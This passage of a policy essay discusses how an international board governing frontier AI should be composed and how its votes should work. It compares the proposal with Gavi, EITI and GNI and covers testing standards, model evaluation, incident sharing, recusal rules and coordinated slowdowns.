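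OpenAI's leaders have also proposed an international body. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted it to coordinate the leading AI developers and make it possible to slow them down. A month later, Altman described a US-led forum whose members would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse risks and give countries and companies that followed its rules access to AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies enforcement as the open question. The "others" could include AI companies, but Altman also wanted the forum to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", which would work badly if the labs could outvote or block the other members.

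Companies and governments have already made some joint commitments on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories on 9 November. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, and the governments include Britain, France, Japan and Canada. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to improve the reporting of serious incidents. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and no NGO is listed. The declaration created no board, so the signatories did not have to decide how much a company's vote should count.

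### How frontier AI differs from vaccines

Gavi can reward vaccine makers with orders for accepting its terms, but accepting a safety limit mostly just delays an AI company. Altman's forum would try to make such limits worth accepting by giving members access to AI. That might attract countries and smaller companies, but it would offer little to companies that already own leading models, which are the ones the forum would most need to restrain.

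AI safety findings can also require more secrecy than health findings. Health agencies can publish the results of a vaccine trial without helping anyone make a weapon, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network might help someone repeat the attack. If an NGO representative has to keep such an account secret, she can't consult her constituency about it before a vote or explain the vote afterwards. A board discussing these findings also couldn't follow the Global Fund's practice of letting each member bring up to nine delegates.

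Vaccine makers knew more than Gavi about their costs, but WHO could check the quality of the vaccines. A few AI companies know more than anyone else about frontier AI systems, and public bodies often need their permission to examine them. A company can therefore know more than a safety board about the board's main subject, as well as about price.

Models also change much faster than vaccines. Contracts under the pneumococcal scheme lasted ten years, while Ho and colleagues observed that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They expected international standard-setting to struggle to keep up, especially where many kinds of members had to agree.

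Competition between governments for Covid-19 vaccines badly weakened COVAX. The rivalry between the United States and China could make sharing AI even harder, because a better AI model might make a rival more dangerous in a way that vaccines did not. In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, so even allied countries can't assume that a company will be free to share what it has promised. On some questions, a company's home government may have a stronger interest in the outcome than the company does.

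### How much four company votes are worth

Suppose an international board has 20 votes, with eight for governments and four each for companies, NGOs and independent experts. The companies hold a fifth of the votes under every rule below, but their power to block a decision varies greatly. The figures assume that everyone eligible votes.

| Voting rule | Votes needed to pass a motion | Votes that can block it | What the companies need to block it |
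|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all 20 votes | 14 | 7 | All four companies and three allies |
| Two thirds within each group | 6 governments and 3 from every other group | 3 governments, or 2 from any other group | Two companies |
| Companies recused, two thirds of the other 16 votes | 11 | 6 | They have no vote |
| Companies recused, but 14 votes still required | 14 | 3 | Nothing, because their absence counts against the motion |

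Voting by group would let two companies stop a safety rule that all 18 other members supported.

The last two rows show that recusal works only if the voting threshold falls as members step aside. Gavi's threshold does, but EITI and GNI require a fixed number of votes for important decisions. If the imaginary board also used a fixed number, the companies' recusal would have the same effect as four votes against, and opposition from just three other members would defeat a motion.

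Having only the company under review step aside isn't enough. Seven of the remaining 19 votes could block a motion, so the three other companies would need four allies. Those companies may expect to face the same test next month, which gives them a reason to be lenient now.

Recusing all the companies is much safer, though it doesn't exclude people with related interests. Two governments that are home to large AI companies and four experts who depend on those companies for research funding would have the six votes needed to block a motion. The board would need to apply its conflict rules to them too, or at least publish how they voted. Under any of these rules, governments could block a motion on their own but could not pass one without support from another group.

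### Paying for access and skills in poorer countries

The health funds are the most useful precedent for this task because the board would mainly spend money. Recipient governments need seats because they know which public services could use AI and will have to keep the systems running. Donors also need seats, since the fund can't operate without them. Local businesses and NGOs can point out when a system that looks good in a grant application won't work in a village clinic.

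AI companies would want the fund to choose their models and to make switching difficult. A ministry that has built its medical records around one company's system may find the next contract hard to refuse, even at a higher price. Gavi's experience suggests that suppliers can vote on such a board if they have few seats and recuse themselves from purchasing decisions. One or two of 20 votes would be enough. Suppliers should also leave discussions about how to bargain with them, which Gavi doesn't require when no vote takes place.

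The fund shouldn't copy the pneumococcal scheme's long contracts. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The cost of running a model may fall at a different rate, but a ten-year price ceiling would probably become far too high long before it expired. Velasco and colleagues recommend a first round of about 12 months, which would let a country change suppliers before it became too dependent on one.

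Companies can also invest without the fund. Velasco and colleagues list Microsoft commitments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $300 million in South Africa. The total is more than eight times the initial $400 million for Current AI, which a coalition of governments, philanthropies and technology companies launched in Paris to pay for public datasets and open tools. Commercial investment may benefit a country, but it goes where companies expect to profit, so a fund would add most in countries that attract little of it.

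Supplying a powerful general-purpose model also spreads whatever dangerous abilities it has, a problem with no real parallel at Gavi. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept safety rules. Governments should decide which states to supply separately from the board's ordinary grants, and without the companies, which would profit from a larger market. For many purposes, an older, weaker model would be enough and carry less risk.

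The second problem is that access may achieve little by itself. A school without reliable electricity or trained teachers won't benefit much from a cheap AI subscription. Ho and colleagues doubted whether their Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development. Recipient countries would be the first to know if it failed to do so, which is a good reason to give them as many votes as donors, as the Global Fund does.

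### Writing test standards

A test standard specifies what evaluators should measure, how to measure it and which results should cause concern. Writing one takes measurement experts, the governments that will rely on the results and the companies that understand the models. Smaller and open-source developers should also take part, because an expensive test may drive them out of the market. Cohere, whose chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, signed the Paris Declaration alongside two of them, so firms with opposing interests can at least work on the same text.

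All companies benefit from an easy test, and the largest may also benefit from one that only they can afford. A board member who can't judge the technical details can't easily see either bias. GNI shows how a weak standard can last for years when companies help to govern it. Every company passed, partly because the standard required mainly good faith and gradual improvement.

Companies should advise on standards but not vote on them. They could propose tests and warn when a method doesn't work, and the board should publish their comments and its replies so that outsiders can see how companies influenced the standards. Independent members and governments would vote on the final text, including the level of danger at which stricter rules apply.

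GNI's record gives little sign that having a vote makes companies more willing to accept strict rules, which weakens any objection from a company that it won't follow a standard it had no vote on. Companies also need the standard for their own purposes, since a developer that sells in many countries would rather take one recognised test than a different one in each. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to help build industry-led standards "with or without government support".

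Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that OpenAI wants AI safety institutes around the world to help set standards through CAISI, the testing centre in the American Commerce Department. This would put public scientists in charge of much of the work, which is an advantage over an industry body. But it would also give one government a central position, and Chinese developers would have good reason to distrust the result. The signatories of the Paris Declaration looked instead to an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which spreads the work more widely but has no power to settle disagreements.

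The board could decide which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable, but it would be too slow to update every test, so it could leave that to a small technical committee as models improve. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest working with faster expert bodies, and leaving urgent risks at first to a smaller group of countries with frontier developers or relevant expertise. The committee would need close supervision, because a change that looks technical can decide which models pass.

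### Testing models

Once a standard exists, someone has to test particular models against it. The testers need access to each model, staff who can try to make it misbehave, and help from security agencies when the tests concern weapons or hacking. They also need the company's engineers to run the model and explain how it works. Those engineers have a direct conflict of interest, since a bad result could delay a product that cost billions of dollars to develop.

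Competitors also have a conflict of interest, since they may want a rival's model held back or may prefer a lenient precedent. All companies should therefore stay out of the verdict. The company under test could correct factual errors in the draft, but it shouldn't choose its tester or pay one directly. EITI, which stopped countries under review from choosing their own validators, is a better guide than GNI, where each company hires its own assessor.

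A 20-member board shouldn't decide individual cases, because too many people would see dangerous findings and few could judge them. It would appoint the testers, guarantee their budget and check that they followed the standard. A small panel with security clearance could decide each case and tell the full board as much as it safely could. Some NGO members would have to trust a summary, so the NGOs should choose at least one member of the panel.

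The companies' promises on evaluators' access remain weak. In September, the leaders who signed the joint call asked for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. Seven weeks later in Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. Five of the nine governments in Paris (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September call.

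The softer wording suits the companies, but it is only slight evidence of capture. Four of the Paris governments were not on the original September list and may have wanted softer wording themselves. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise. Without earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell who asked for the change.

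A board without legal power could not test a model if its developer refused. Governments could give the board that power by keeping untested models out of their markets. Ho and colleagues compare this to countries that close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. Together, the European Union and the other signatories of the September call would be a large enough market to matter to most companies. They would have much less influence over models that developers use only internally, which may include the most capable ones.

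China is unlikely to let foreign testers examine its best models, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese officials see the results for American ones. National institutes could instead test their own country's models by a common method and exchange conclusions. This would be weaker than international inspection, since each institute would have to trust the others, but rival countries could share some results without handing over the models.

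### Sharing incident reports

Companies have to take part in any system for reporting AI incidents because they usually see the first signs. Harmed organisations and independent researchers should also be able to report incidents. Governments need to receive the urgent reports and warn anyone else at risk.

A company has reasons to stay quiet about incidents, since a report may bring a lawsuit or an investigation, damage its reputation and reveal its work to competitors. It also has reasons to take part in sharing them, because a weakness in one company's model may exist in others, and an early warning from a competitor could prevent an expensive failure. Because companies have both kinds of interest, incident sharing is the safety task on which a company vote is easiest to defend.

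Company members could vote on practical matters such as the format of reports, the security of the reporting system and the handling of trade secrets. They should not decide what counts as an incident or whether the public learns about it, because they could define "incident" so narrowly that the system would receive very few reports even with excellent participation.

GNI is a somewhat encouraging example because companies there discuss difficult cases with their critics in confidence. But its reviewers are not allowed to ask for confidential information that an assessor has left out. Under the same rule, an incident system could not investigate a suspicious gap. Its secretariat should therefore be free to ask follow-up questions and to tell governments when a company won't answer. Gavi's silence about COVAX's late deliveries shows that too much confidentiality can harm the people who need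 the information.

OpenAI wants a shared scale for classifying incidents, both in testing and after release. Including tests is important because the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. The signatories in Paris supported common classifications and timely warnings among companies, among governments, and between the two. They did not commit to a permanent arrangement, only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

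The governments were firmer about whistleblowers, promising secure and confidential channels for employees and others who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. Such a channel would be a useful check on a mixed board, because it could reveal an incident that a company had decided not to report. The board should receive these warnings through its independent members, so that the whistleblower's employer doesn't read them first.

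Washington and Beijing are planning a channel for AI incidents that doesn't include companies. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set it up. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A mixed board could make this channel more useful by giving both countries the same definitions and by collecting reports that companies might be reluctant to send directly to a government. It couldn't replace the channel, because neither government would send military secrets to a board that included NGOs and foreign companies.

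### Slowing or halting development

A decision to slow frontier AI would need the support of the governments that can enforce it, above all the United States and China. If only one of them agreed, its companies would slow down while their foreign competitors did not. The board would also need technical experts to judge when a slowdown was justified and inspectors to check that everyone had complied.

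Every AI company would have an interest in whether to pause, but their interests would differ. A company about to release a profitable model would probably oppose a pause. One that was already ahead might welcome a pause that preserved its lead, while one that had fallen behind might want a limit that applied only to the leader. Companies should explain what a pause would involve and how to carry it out safely, but others should make the decision.

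OpenAI has gone unusually far in accepting limits. Its policy statement promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements make it harder for the company to reject such limits later, but they require little of it now because no existing body could act on them.

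None of the boards examined earlier is a close precedent. EITI has suspended countries, but they could still sell oil. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business, but only because American law makes membership compulsory. A voluntary international board would have no legal backing and no large purchase order to withhold, and members could leave as soon as it called for a halt.

In Paris, developers promised to build ways of shutting down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. This could be more valuable than the rest of the declaration, because a board can't halt a system that the developer can't stop. But the promise doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to order a shutdown.

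Checking compliance would be harder still. Ho and colleagues describe methods ranging from asking developers to report their own training runs to detecting and inspecting large data centres. Frontier training needs many computer chips, which makes big projects easier to find, and automated monitoring might allow inspectors to check a project without learning its secrets. But each country would worry that the other was cheating or using inspections to spy. Negotiators struggled to agree on inspections for chemical weapons and never agreed on them for biological weapons.

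The United States and China have only begun to discuss the subject. The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). A day later the two governments announced a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China describes it as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and does not mention limits on development. Altman's forum would have trouble filling the gap because he wants the United States to lead it, which China has good reason to reject.

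Some countries might start without the two rivals. Ho and colleagues point out that a club of like-minded governments can decide more quickly, but may find it harder to bring in others once the rules are written. Its members could refuse to buy a dangerous model and keep it out of their markets.

A mixed board could still do useful work before a halt. The September call proposed that an international institution bring governments together once models reach a certain level of capability. The board could define that level in advance, and its independent members could announce, based on the testers' findings, that a model had reached it. Governments would then have to meet and respond in public. If the United States and China stayed away, though, the governments that met could not stop a training run in either country.
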